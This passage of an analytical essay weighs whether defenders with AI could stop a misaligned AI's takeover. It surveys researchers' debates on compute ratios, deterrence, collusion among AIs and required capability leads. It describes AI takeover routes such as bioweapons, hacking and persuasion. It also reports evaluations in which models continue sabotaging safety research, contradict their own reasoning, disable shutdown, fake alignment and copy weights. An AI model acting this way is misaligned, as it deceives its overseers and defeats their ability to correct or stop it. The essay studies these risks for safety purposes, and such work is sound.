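Barak gives the argument in words. As a numerical example, suppose attackers have 2 percent of the world's computing power, defenders use 10 percent, and businesses use 88 percent. Defenders need $k$ times the attackers' computing power. If $k$ is 3, they need only 6 percent and hold out. If $k$ is 8, they need 16 percent and lose, even though 98 percent of the world's computing power is not used for attacks. They could borrow from businesses if they noticed the attack in time. The outcome therefore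 depends on how much AI capacity defenders can trust and use, not just on whether the world's total greatly exceeds any single system's, as Drexler expects.

Barak admits that $k$ might change as AI improves, but he gives reasons why it should not become enormous. He argues that the difficulty of an attack grows faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He also thinks that in many successful large attacks the defender had more to gain from better intelligence, meaning both information and reasoning ability. And as long as aligned superintelligent AI is dominant, he expects it to discover dangerous technologies first, which gives people time to prepare. That time helps little if the technology has no affordable countermeasure.

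LeCun is more confident than Barak. In the Facebook debate, he claimed that a machine designed only to neutralize an evil superintelligent one would win every time if the two had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. In the post that Muehlhauser reproduces, he adds that the general AI must use some of its resources to take over the world, while the narrow one uses all of its resources to stop it. He gives the example of a $30 toy that can beat most people at chess.

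But a chess computer only has to play chess. An AI guarding against takeover has to recognize hacking, manipulation and dangerous laboratory work, perhaps all in one plan, and a system that can do that is not very specialized. LeCun's claim is more plausible once the defenders have found the attacker and know where it runs. He adds that smarter machines need more hardware and power, which makes them vulnerable to physical attack. Physical attack works well against one large data center, but much less well against the millions of copies on rented servers that Karnofsky describes.

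The attacker's share of resources can also change quickly, as Buterin explained in a 2024 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, so an AI that starts with twice its rival's power keeps that ratio. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases, even if the lead starts small. In the worst case, somebody discovers a way to multiply computing power by, for example, 100 and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else does. Buterin doubted that competitors would stay close in power in such an unpredictable environment. He put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 percent, so he did not assume that defense would succeed.

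### Protection in time, and the chance of deterrence

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin left aside the debates about when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default. He concentrated on the final attack, in which the misaligned AI, called Consensus-1, uses biological weapons and then drones. He argues that defenders could make such a clean victory unlikely, and that his case becomes stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. For protection to reach more than a small community of hobbyists, he sets three preconditions:

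- Local authorities, whether people or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack the defenses of all the other countries, cities or security zones and disable them immediately.
- Consensus-1 does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

He thinks whether governments have local control depends on choices made in the next few years. They could all come to depend on one contractor (his example is the software company Palantir), or they could combine locally developed and open-source technology. Buying from a single supplier may well be cheaper, but it would give an attacker one system to capture instead of dozens.

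Buterin expects good defensive tools to win out in the long run against both hacking and persuasion, which many pessimists consider lost causes for the defense. He recognizes that getting these tools to everyone would be very difficult on the timeline of *AI 2027*. If all the important decisions fall within one election cycle, he would settle for giving tools against persuasion to the politicians, civil servants, programmers and others who make those decisions. He says many of these people already consult several AIs.

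Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, but in the same essay he gives some reasons to worry about timing. Aviation took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometer about a hundredfold, and he does not think people have 50 years to make AI safe. He also notes that AI that finds software flaws would be of little use without a system for sending authenticated repairs to the computers that need them. People have to build that system beforehand. As a reason to worry less, he cites how quickly governments imposed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

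Protection that is late or incomplete could still prevent an attack. Buterin claims that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. Defenders who reduce that chance from 95 to 70 percent would prevent the attack, even though it would probably have succeeded.

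If the AI values its present position at only 20, a 70 percent chance is more than enough. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or delete it tomorrow may have almost nothing to lose by attacking today. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that is content with its present position, which is also the one whose existing power should worry people. Deterrence also works only if the AI estimates its chances accurately. Barak thinks many historical attacks, including Pearl Harbor, would not have happened if the attackers had predicted the outcome better. A superintelligent AI might predict better than a human government, though an AI that estimates accurately would also notice when the defenders were bluffing.

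### Who should have the defensive AI

These authors put their weight on different premises, so different discoveries would damage their arguments:

| Author | Premise that carries the most weight | Discovery that would damage it most |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Defenders have superintelligent services first | General agents can take over before anyone has prepared |
| Barak and Edelman | Short-term AI is trustworthy and nearly as useful as long-term AI | Training on short tasks often produces hidden long-term goals |
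| Barak | Defenders have more computing power | Attack is so cheap that no realistic surplus is enough |
| LeCun | Specialized AI beats general AI | General systems routinely evade specialized guards |
| Bengio | Research can produce trustworthy defensive AI | Shared methods give every laboratory's AI the same flaw |
| Buterin | Nobody gets far ahead | One AI makes a sudden leap that others cannot copy |

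The differences lead to conflicting advice, most obviously about secrecy. Bengio wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods confidential, along with any capability advances they make on the way, because a rogue AI could read published defenses on the Internet and design attacks around them. He also expects rogue AI to come from recently published research, so laboratories that keep their own advances secret could stay ahead of it. That reasoning fails if the rogue AI starts inside one of the laboratories, or inside a company whose unpublished work is more advanced than theirs.

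Buterin thinks hostility to open-source AI becomes more dangerous if his argument is right. He says defense is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and supports public AI projects that would give infrastructure operators tools they can use quickly. But he doesn't think openness alone makes it good to accelerate the most advanced AI. Bengio expects his laboratories to share some safety methods with all countries. So the two could agree to distribute a program that repairs hospital software but disagree about publishing the model that wrote it.

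Both of them fear a single dominant AI. Buterin argues that building one and making sure it is aligned could reduce safety, because if it later became misaligned, nobody would have any countermeasures left. He points out that even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, humanity's survival still depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. He also concludes that American labs could reduce safety by racing to beat China, as could well-meaning people who join the leading lab to help it win faster.

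He still favors slowing superintelligent AI down, since ten years of preparation are better than three and thirty are better still. He thinks the least intrusive way to do this is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no military exemption. He also still considers alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies worthwhile. He calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as though they were nearly certain.

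Buterin disagrees with Drexler most sharply over surveillance. Drexler's prepared world needs enough surveillance to limit what any untrustworthy actor can build. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because a powerful AI could subvert a central system of surveillance and enforcement and use it to attack. Filters and repaired software are much harder to turn against the people they protect, but they can't find a hidden weapons factory, which Drexler's inspectors might discover while it was still small enough to close.

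## The case that defensive AI will fall short

Some researchers expect a misaligned AI to win even against defenders who have advanced AI. They agree that the capabilities needed for takeover should be measured relative to those of the defenders, but they reject at least one of the five premises of the optimistic case.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) stated a condition under which people with aligned AI would keep their share of the future. The condition is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

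The word "stealing" comes from game theory, where a player steals a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. Christiano explained in the comments that an aligned AI would find its plan by using the same procedure its opponent used, not by watching the opponent and copying it.

In his example, misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups with 1 percent each. That makes 100 groups of equal size, and if the assumption holds, the human groups can all do as well as the AI. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share $x$ of the eventual influence:

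$$100x = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 0.01 \quad \text{and} \quad 99x = 0.99.$$

Humans therefore keep 99 percent of the total on average, but if one group were bound to win everything, humans would still lose everything one time in a hundred. The calculation also assumes that the total is fixed. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment that a group that can threaten to destroy part of the total may have bargaining power that the symmetry argument leaves out.

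Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, but he thinks it is close enough to true that people can basically act as if it were. He also thinks a large majority could often just stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. The failure he considers most important is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. Building a smarter AI would then be a good strategy for an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, but a bad one for anyone who wants something else.

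Rohin Shah agreed that a united majority with aligned AI would probably keep its 99 percent share, but was unsure how such a majority would come about. In the scenarios he usually worries about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, so misaligned AI ends up with most of the resources. Kokotajlo made a similar point about Buterin's local defenses, arguing that France could protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to Consensus-1's army of robots and drones, which the world's two largest economies would have built.

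Shah and Kokotajlo deny that defenders will have more resources than the attacker. They are right if countries have already handed their industry to misaligned AI, as both the United States and China do in *AI 2027*. The objection is much weaker if the AI has just escaped onto a few rented servers.

### Strategies that a majority cannot copy

Several of the other failures Christiano describes arise because people are easier to hurt than software. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people cannot make the same threat against it. Christiano notes that machines may also be more vulnerable than people in some ways, since they depend on a lot of complicated infrastructure.

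If an aligned AI does whatever a certain person wants, an attacker can also redirect the AI by persuading that person to want something else. People could guard against this by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano thinks they may find that much harder to accept than physical isolation.

A minority can also use threats that make no sense for a majority. Suppose agents who make up 1 percent of the world threaten to destroy it unless they receive half. The other 99 percent can't copy this strategy. Christiano was unsure how serious this problem is but could imagine it being a big deal. He was less worried about reckless AIs that take risks others avoid, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

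AIs may also find it easier than humans to cooperate. If their goals are simple enough to write down, they can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together while 99 human groups are still arguing about how to govern a joint project. Christiano thinks people have adequate substitutes, such as dividing what a project produces and bargaining later over its use, or holding a lottery for control of pooled resources. Governments often divide the proceeds of joint projects, but the United States and China seem less likely to agree to a lottery.

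Finally, people want to spend most of their resources on living. Suppose an AI holds 1 percent of all resources and puts all of it into gaining long-run influence, while humans put in a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI's expected share of that influence rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, which Christiano rounds to 10. He adds that a majority might recover some of this loss, for example by taxing savers.

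These failures mostly undermine the premise that having 99 percent of the world's resources is enough to keep defenders safe. Few of them lead to takeover by themselves. An AI that grows from 1 percent of those resources to 9 percent has gained a lot but still does not control the world. The plague is more worrying because its success depends on whether 1 percent of the world's resources is enough to make one and whether the other 99 percent can stop it from spreading.

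### An AI that defers to its users

In comments on the essay, Wei Dai raised a problem that remains even if alignment succeeds. Christiano wants aligned AI to be "corrigible", which roughly means it keeps its users informed and lets them correct it or shut it down. Dai objected that such an AI, by respecting its users' wishes, also inherits their mistakes, while a misaligned opponent can plan for the long term without consulting anyone.

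He compared the user to a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the opponent is getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every decision to an AI of their own that simply tries to win.

Christiano replied that users can express their wishes broadly. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company because they have heard that car companies are profitable, they can tell it to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits, or simply to acquire influence they can use later. If users would expect the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful, an AI that serves them well will gather those too.

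Dai suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in two senses. The preferences seemed narrow, like wanting an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody, when Christiano argued that such AI was safe, but they seemed to include acquiring influence in general when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that he had meant the narrow versions as a step in training, and that the AI people eventually deploy would serve what they would want on reflection.

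But such an AI might resist a user who tried to switch it off, if it judged that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

His answer deals with the chess example, because the player can tell the AI to win and leave the moves to it. But the player then has to trust moves they cannot follow. Dai's objection therefore shows that defenders may have to choose between competing at full strength and checking each decision, though not that they must lose. This makes the premise of trust more important. It is also awkward for Barak and Edelman, whose plan keeps humans in charge of strategy so that they can rely on AI they are able to check.

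### When the attacker builds the defenses

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thinks Buterin overlooked who would make the defensive technology. In the thread where Kokotajlo answered Buterin, Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* AIs would make all of it, and that the best AIs belong to a single coalition. If a device would block the takeover, the coalition could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

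Buterin suggested, for instance, that people in such an advanced world should have wearable devices that make and inject medicines on the spot. Kokotajlo doesn't expect there to be an aligned rival that could build them, because the first superintelligences would use their lead to prevent one from emerging, through mergers or by driving other companies out of business. That would leave only the misaligned AIs of OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, to develop the devices, and they would sabotage them if that helped their plans.

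Starting work on defenses earlier may not help. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that he would get stuck on the tools meant to protect people from superhuman persuasion. In his view, nobody would have the technical ability to build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

Having more companies might not help either. Demski thinks that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. They would also have good commercial reasons to copy what had already worked, because a failed training run can be extremely expensive.

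The researcher Tom Davidson questioned whether an AI could withhold so much without revealing itself. He imagined that OpenBrain's employees, wanting to survive, ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts propose a great idea that the AI missed, this is some evidence that the AI is misaligned, and the company can train it not to hold back. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would go to this much trouble and was unsure how much it would help, but he was more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

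Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best things OpenAI could do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, he thinks OpenAI might well be doing none of them, yet people have not agreed that this proves bad intent. OpenBrain's AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that the AI was evil, but they would not be able to persuade enough of the others.

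Finnveden thought the analogy underestimated the employees. A few nonprofits would have little influence over OpenAI, but a company's power over its own AI is closer to the substantial influence that the US government and most of civil society would have over OpenAI if they acted together. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company that was united behind defensive work and did not trust its AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trust the AI and a few junior employees don't.

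Davidson's check is also better at finding missing technology than flawed technology. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that invents a deadly virus slightly different from all others and then supplies air filters that stop every virus except that one. Air filters would appear on both lists of projects, so comparing the lists would not expose the flaw. To find it, the experts would have to test the filters against a virus they had never heard of.

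UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute on four of Anthropic's Claude models, which acted as research agents inside AI companies in 297 simulated scenarios. The institute found no case of a model starting to sabotage safety research unprompted, and the two newest models almost never refused to help with it.

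UK AISI also gave the models work histories in which an agent had already begun sabotage, to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the history contained reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning contradicted what it told users. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was between 5 and 8 percent.

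These results are mildly reassuring about today's models, but all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, which may have affected how they behaved. The refusal figures matter less for this argument because refusals are easy to see. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that the most dangerous failure is work that quietly supports the wrong conclusion.

According to the argument from sabotage, defenders can't trust their AI. The argument succeeds if every highly capable AI is misaligned and the people in charge don't suspect it. Neither condition is certain, and Kokotajlo's concession to Finnveden suggests that the second matters a good deal. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, likewise thinks that people's ability to evaluate alignment in 2028 may matter more than their ability to build an aligned AI of human-level ability. Misaligned AIs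 would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, perhaps for a long time, and he thinks this could seriously constrain AIs that are only somewhat superhuman.

### Would misaligned AIs combine against humanity?

If there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, Finnveden thinks they will probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF replied that one of three such AIs might do better by offering to defeat the other two for humanity, in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, than by splitting everything three ways. Defenders might get help this way from an AI that they cannot trust in general.

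Whether that offer is attractive depends on how far the AI trusts people to keep their side of it. Suppose $n$ AIs would share the world equally after a takeover that succeeds with probability $p$. Humans offer one of them a share $h$, and $q$ is the probability that they win with its help and then pay. An AI that simply wants as many resources as possible should side with humans if

$$qh > \frac{p}{n}.$$

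If three AIs would split the future equally and their takeover has a 95 percent chance of success, joining it is worth about 32 percent of the future to each of them. An offer of 80 percent is worth more than this if $q$, the chance that people keep their word, is above 40 percent, but an offer of 5 percent is worth less even if $q$ is 100 percent.

Finnveden doubts that humanity would credibly offer an AI a large share of the future, and notes that giving one away would be a serious loss in itself. Davidson replies that a small share could be enough for an AI that values each additional gain less than the last. Such an AI might value 5 percent of the future almost as much as a third, and prefer whichever it was more likely to get.

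Davidson also thinks people can make more credible promises than AIs plotting a takeover. People can use legal institutions they are committed to upholding, while an AI plotting a takeover is planning to lie and break the law, which gives its partners reason to doubt it. He compares this to revolutions in which the victors turn on each other. Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't rely on promises, because they would try to ensure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover.

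Thane Ruthenis argued in the same thread that unaided humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or verify that the deal was genuine, so the superintelligence would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to check its compliance, it would supply tools that did not work. It could even use a mathematical proof to exploit errors in proof-checking software or in its readers' minds.

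This seems right for an AI vastly more capable than everyone trying to check it, but less so for one whose accusations people can investigate. Davidson suggests that an informer might point to evidence that people can understand, such as another AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company. Finnveden agrees that people should try to make deals, but expects that at some point they won't be able to tell which AI's accusations are true. He also thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would make a generous offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would become good at making deals while humans might not, but notes that only a few people would have to agree to pay.

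Experiments suggest that defenders shouldn't assume one AI will report another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including models from several competing developers, acted to protect another model without being given that goal. The models introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to be aligned and copied model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. But protecting a model from shutdown is very different from planning a takeover with it.

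So misaligned AIs might work together, but nobody has shown that they must. This possibility weakens any plan that relies on rivalry between AIs instead of trust, including Drexler's competing red teams. It weakens a plan less if even one trustworthy AI can check what an informer says.

### Defenders who have to obey the law

Trustworthy AI is also at a disadvantage because it has to obey the law if it follows the intentions of legally liable owners. A misaligned AI can spread to any server it can hack, hire people with stolen money and take resources without consent. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin consider five legal forms that a defensive AI could take.

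Suppose a misaligned AI is running on rented servers in two countries. A security company's defensive AI can protect its clients' computers but may have few rights over the rented servers. An AI police force can act within its own territory once the attacker has broken a law. An AI army can act abroad, but normally not against its own country's citizens, and the other country may treat its intervention as an act of war. An AI security service can work in secret, but it risks the same escalation if it is discovered. An AI that takes over the functions of a state or closely advises its leader could do anything the constitution allows, but people would then depend on its alignment more than on anyone else's.

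Defenders can legally shut down a misaligned AI if its owner consents. But the owner may not believe that it is dangerous, or may want it to take over because they believe it would run the world better. Police AI might then be the only lawful option, and the police would have no grounds to act against an AI that gained power entirely through legal persuasion. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AI, but Barten and Martin expect such laws to be hard to pass unless the public understands the risk, and warn that the laws could threaten citizens.

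Obeying the law also has advantages. Lawful defenders may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, which an attacker in hiding has to steal or fake. Barten and Martin leave open which side benefits more.

Legal limits mainly handicap defenders when they pursue an attacker. A hospital can repair its own software without anyone's permission, so the limits largely don't affect Buterin's filters and hardened systems. They would constantly restrict LeCun's AI police. Kokotajlo, however, doubts that protection alone will always be feasible. He says societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers because they cannot give everyone body armor that works. Where he is right, legal limits weaken the premise that resources provide protection, since defenders may have the better AI but not be allowed to use it in time.

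### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, disputes the assumption that defenses will be ready before an attack. Some optimists hope that if AI improves continuously, defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI. In the thread on Buterin's reply, Yudkowsky asked them where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots), and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses against the next disaster.

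This is a good argument against the view that gradual progress guarantees timely defense. Chatbots improved gradually and their makers had the most capable AI available, but the harm still came before the defenses. The problem would remain even if defenders had trustworthy AI and plenty of computing power, because somebody also has to decide to build the defense and pay for it.

Yudkowsky's two examples cannot show how often defenses come too late, especially since he chose cases in which they did. OpenAI, by contrast, told the Linux kernel's maintainers about the flaws its AI had found without waiting for an attack. The company had both the AI that found the flaws and a strong reason to get them fixed, because it was about to release that AI to customers. Nobody had as clear a reason to build a chatbot that talks people out of their delusions.

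## How large a lead a misaligned AI would need

Defenders who have trustworthy AI and start building their defenses early enough can still lose because the attacker's AI is more capable. People who agree on much else disagree about how much more capable it would have to be. If a small lead is enough, any leading AI that is misaligned might be able to take over. But if takeover requires a lead equivalent to years of progress, a single company with trustworthy AI could protect everyone, even if its AI were somewhat less capable than the attacker's.

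### Six months in a fast takeoff

When Kokotajlo predicted that trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose, he was thinking of a takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. The more capable AI might find a strategy the defenders' AI had missed or a way to sabotage the defenders' countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the takeoff.

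At least one of those companies would also need AI that it could trust. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely in a race, because he expected "alignment taxes", the progress a company loses by making its AI trustworthy, to exceed three months. On his figures, a company that starts three months behind and then makes its AI trustworthy ends up more than six months behind, which is too far. Even the leading company would fall more than three months behind any close rival that skipped this work. Close competition therefore helps defenders only if alignment causes less delay or the whole group accepts the delay.

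Davidson replied that six months "seems fine", given that both the rollout of broad physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would take several years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs a robot army, which the attacker takes three years to build, and that defenders start on the same designs six months later. If both sides build at a constant rate, defenders have five sixths as many robots when the attacker is ready. But robots can build more robots. If each side's output doubles every year, defenders have about 71 percent as many, and if it doubles every two months, they have only an eighth. So whether six months is fine depends on how fast construction grows as well as on how long it takes.

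It also assumes that the attacker has a lot to build. Slow construction could instead help an AI that takes over by breaking into computers and persuading officials, because such an AI may need few factories, while defenders who rely on sensors and air filters have to install them in millions of buildings.

The AI in Kokotajlo's scenario has a further advantage, because the company that built it and the US government both trust it. He described such an AI as the superior player and said it also held the better hand of cards. A lead in months measures only the AI's capability. An AI that is six months ahead but has to hide on rented servers is in a much weaker position and may need a longer lead to win.

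Davidson concluded that if defenders can survive being six months behind, one company solving alignment makes the world safer even if the others don't, which gives governments a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. For example, if each of four companies has an independent 30 percent chance of building trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent ($1 - 0.7^4$). The chances are not independent, because the companies use similar methods. A merged project would also have no close rival, so it could spend longer on alignment, which might raise its chance well above 30 percent.

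### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project, or one AI, could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI improves gradually, though people who expect gradual improvement often conclude otherwise. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

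He argues from military history. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger, on the same scale, than the whole world of around 1910. He also notes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world during the industrial era. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

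Leads of that length are fairly common, and Kokotajlo thought a company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. It would use everything that others published plus its own secrets, so it could be ahead of each rival without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. He expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying, since people and their institutions would stay much the same. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project.

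In his illustration, the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years of progress, and the low end of that range is well short of the 30 years his comparison requires.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 300 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year, so the company is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival can make the same 300 discoveries in about four months. The company would need 3,000 secret discoveries to stay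 three years ahead.

A conqueror needs a shorter lead in a fast world, but that does not make the argument sound. In this example, a 30-year lead at the old speed and a three-year lead at the new speed both equal 3,000 discoveries, and the company's lead is still 300. Faster progress reduces the number of months in both the lead the company has and the lead it needs, but the company remains as far from a decisive advantage as before.

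Kokotajlo compares two projects that share none of their ideas to identical cars accelerating on a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply.

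He still believes that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive advantage, and that leads of four months to three years are common today. After his correction, the important factor is how much of the progress happens in private. He suggests that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough private progress for a decisive advantage. A misaligned AI could plausibly be in this position if it does most of its company's research and the company publishes little, but probably not if it depends on the same published papers as everyone else.

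The attacker's starting size also matters. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but didn't extend this to smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that gains control of the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, not one that goes to war with it. In the scenarios he had in mind, the company's own AIs have usually taken over the company first.

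One commenter on the review suggested an upper limit on the advantage an attacker would need. An AI that controlled resources equal to more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by military force alone, however persuasive it was. The lower limit is much harder to estimate, because individuals have come fairly close to ruling large parts of the world with little or no technological advantage.

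### What a month of lead is worth

A lead in months can be turned into a ratio of time horizons. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, an AI with a lead of $L$ months has a time horizon longer than its rival's by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
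| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Kokotajlo would be more hopeful with a three-month lead. If the horizon doubles every month, that lead amounts to an eightfold difference in horizon. This is larger than the 2.8-fold difference from a six-month lead when the horizon doubles every four months.

The same ratio of time horizons can give an attacker a large or small advantage, depending on the attack. Suppose the defenders' AI can do 10-hour tasks half the time, and the attacker's can do 28-hour tasks half the time. If the attack splits neatly into 10-hour pieces, both systems can do it, and the attacker gains little from its longer horizon. But the defenders' AI may hardly ever manage an attack with a step that takes 28 hours and can't be divided. If the attacker's horizon were 64 times as long as the defenders', it would be 640 hours, or about four months of a person's full-time work. A gap that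 wide would probably matter in most contests, but it still wouldn't get the attacker into a computer that has no flaw to exploit.

The same lead can look steady on a different measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is always 7 points. On the time-horizon scale, the same lead is a constant ratio, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Neither scale was designed to predict the outcome of a conflict.

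### How far apart today's models are

The leading models replace one another quickly. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay was about seven weeks.

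A model's seven-week stay at the top does not measure the leading company's lead over the second. A company can replace its own top model and keep its lead. A rival can also be very close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro less than seven weeks after the latter came out.

Defenders who want to run AI on their own machines, as Buterin recommends, need open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

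The same 8-point gap can mean a lag of anything from four months to more than eight, depending on how it is converted to time. Epoch's four-month figure uses a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher raises the lag to six months. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives about seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

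The lag also varies with the kind of task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on another general index, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

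UK AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. The networks also have no active defenders, so a model that gets through one might fail against a company watching for it.

UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking in 2025, so the later figure of 4 to 7 months suggested that the gap was narrowing, but newer figures show less sign of this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, trailed by 6 to 7 months on a version of the index for hacking. The two organizations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. The Decoder reports that in a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American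 models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

All these lags measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level, which can make the followers seem closer than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had reached 60. Open models might take much longer than 3.4 months to gain those 9 points. UK AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement in hacking that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

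The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Models small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer may lag further still. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that they match the frontier within a year.

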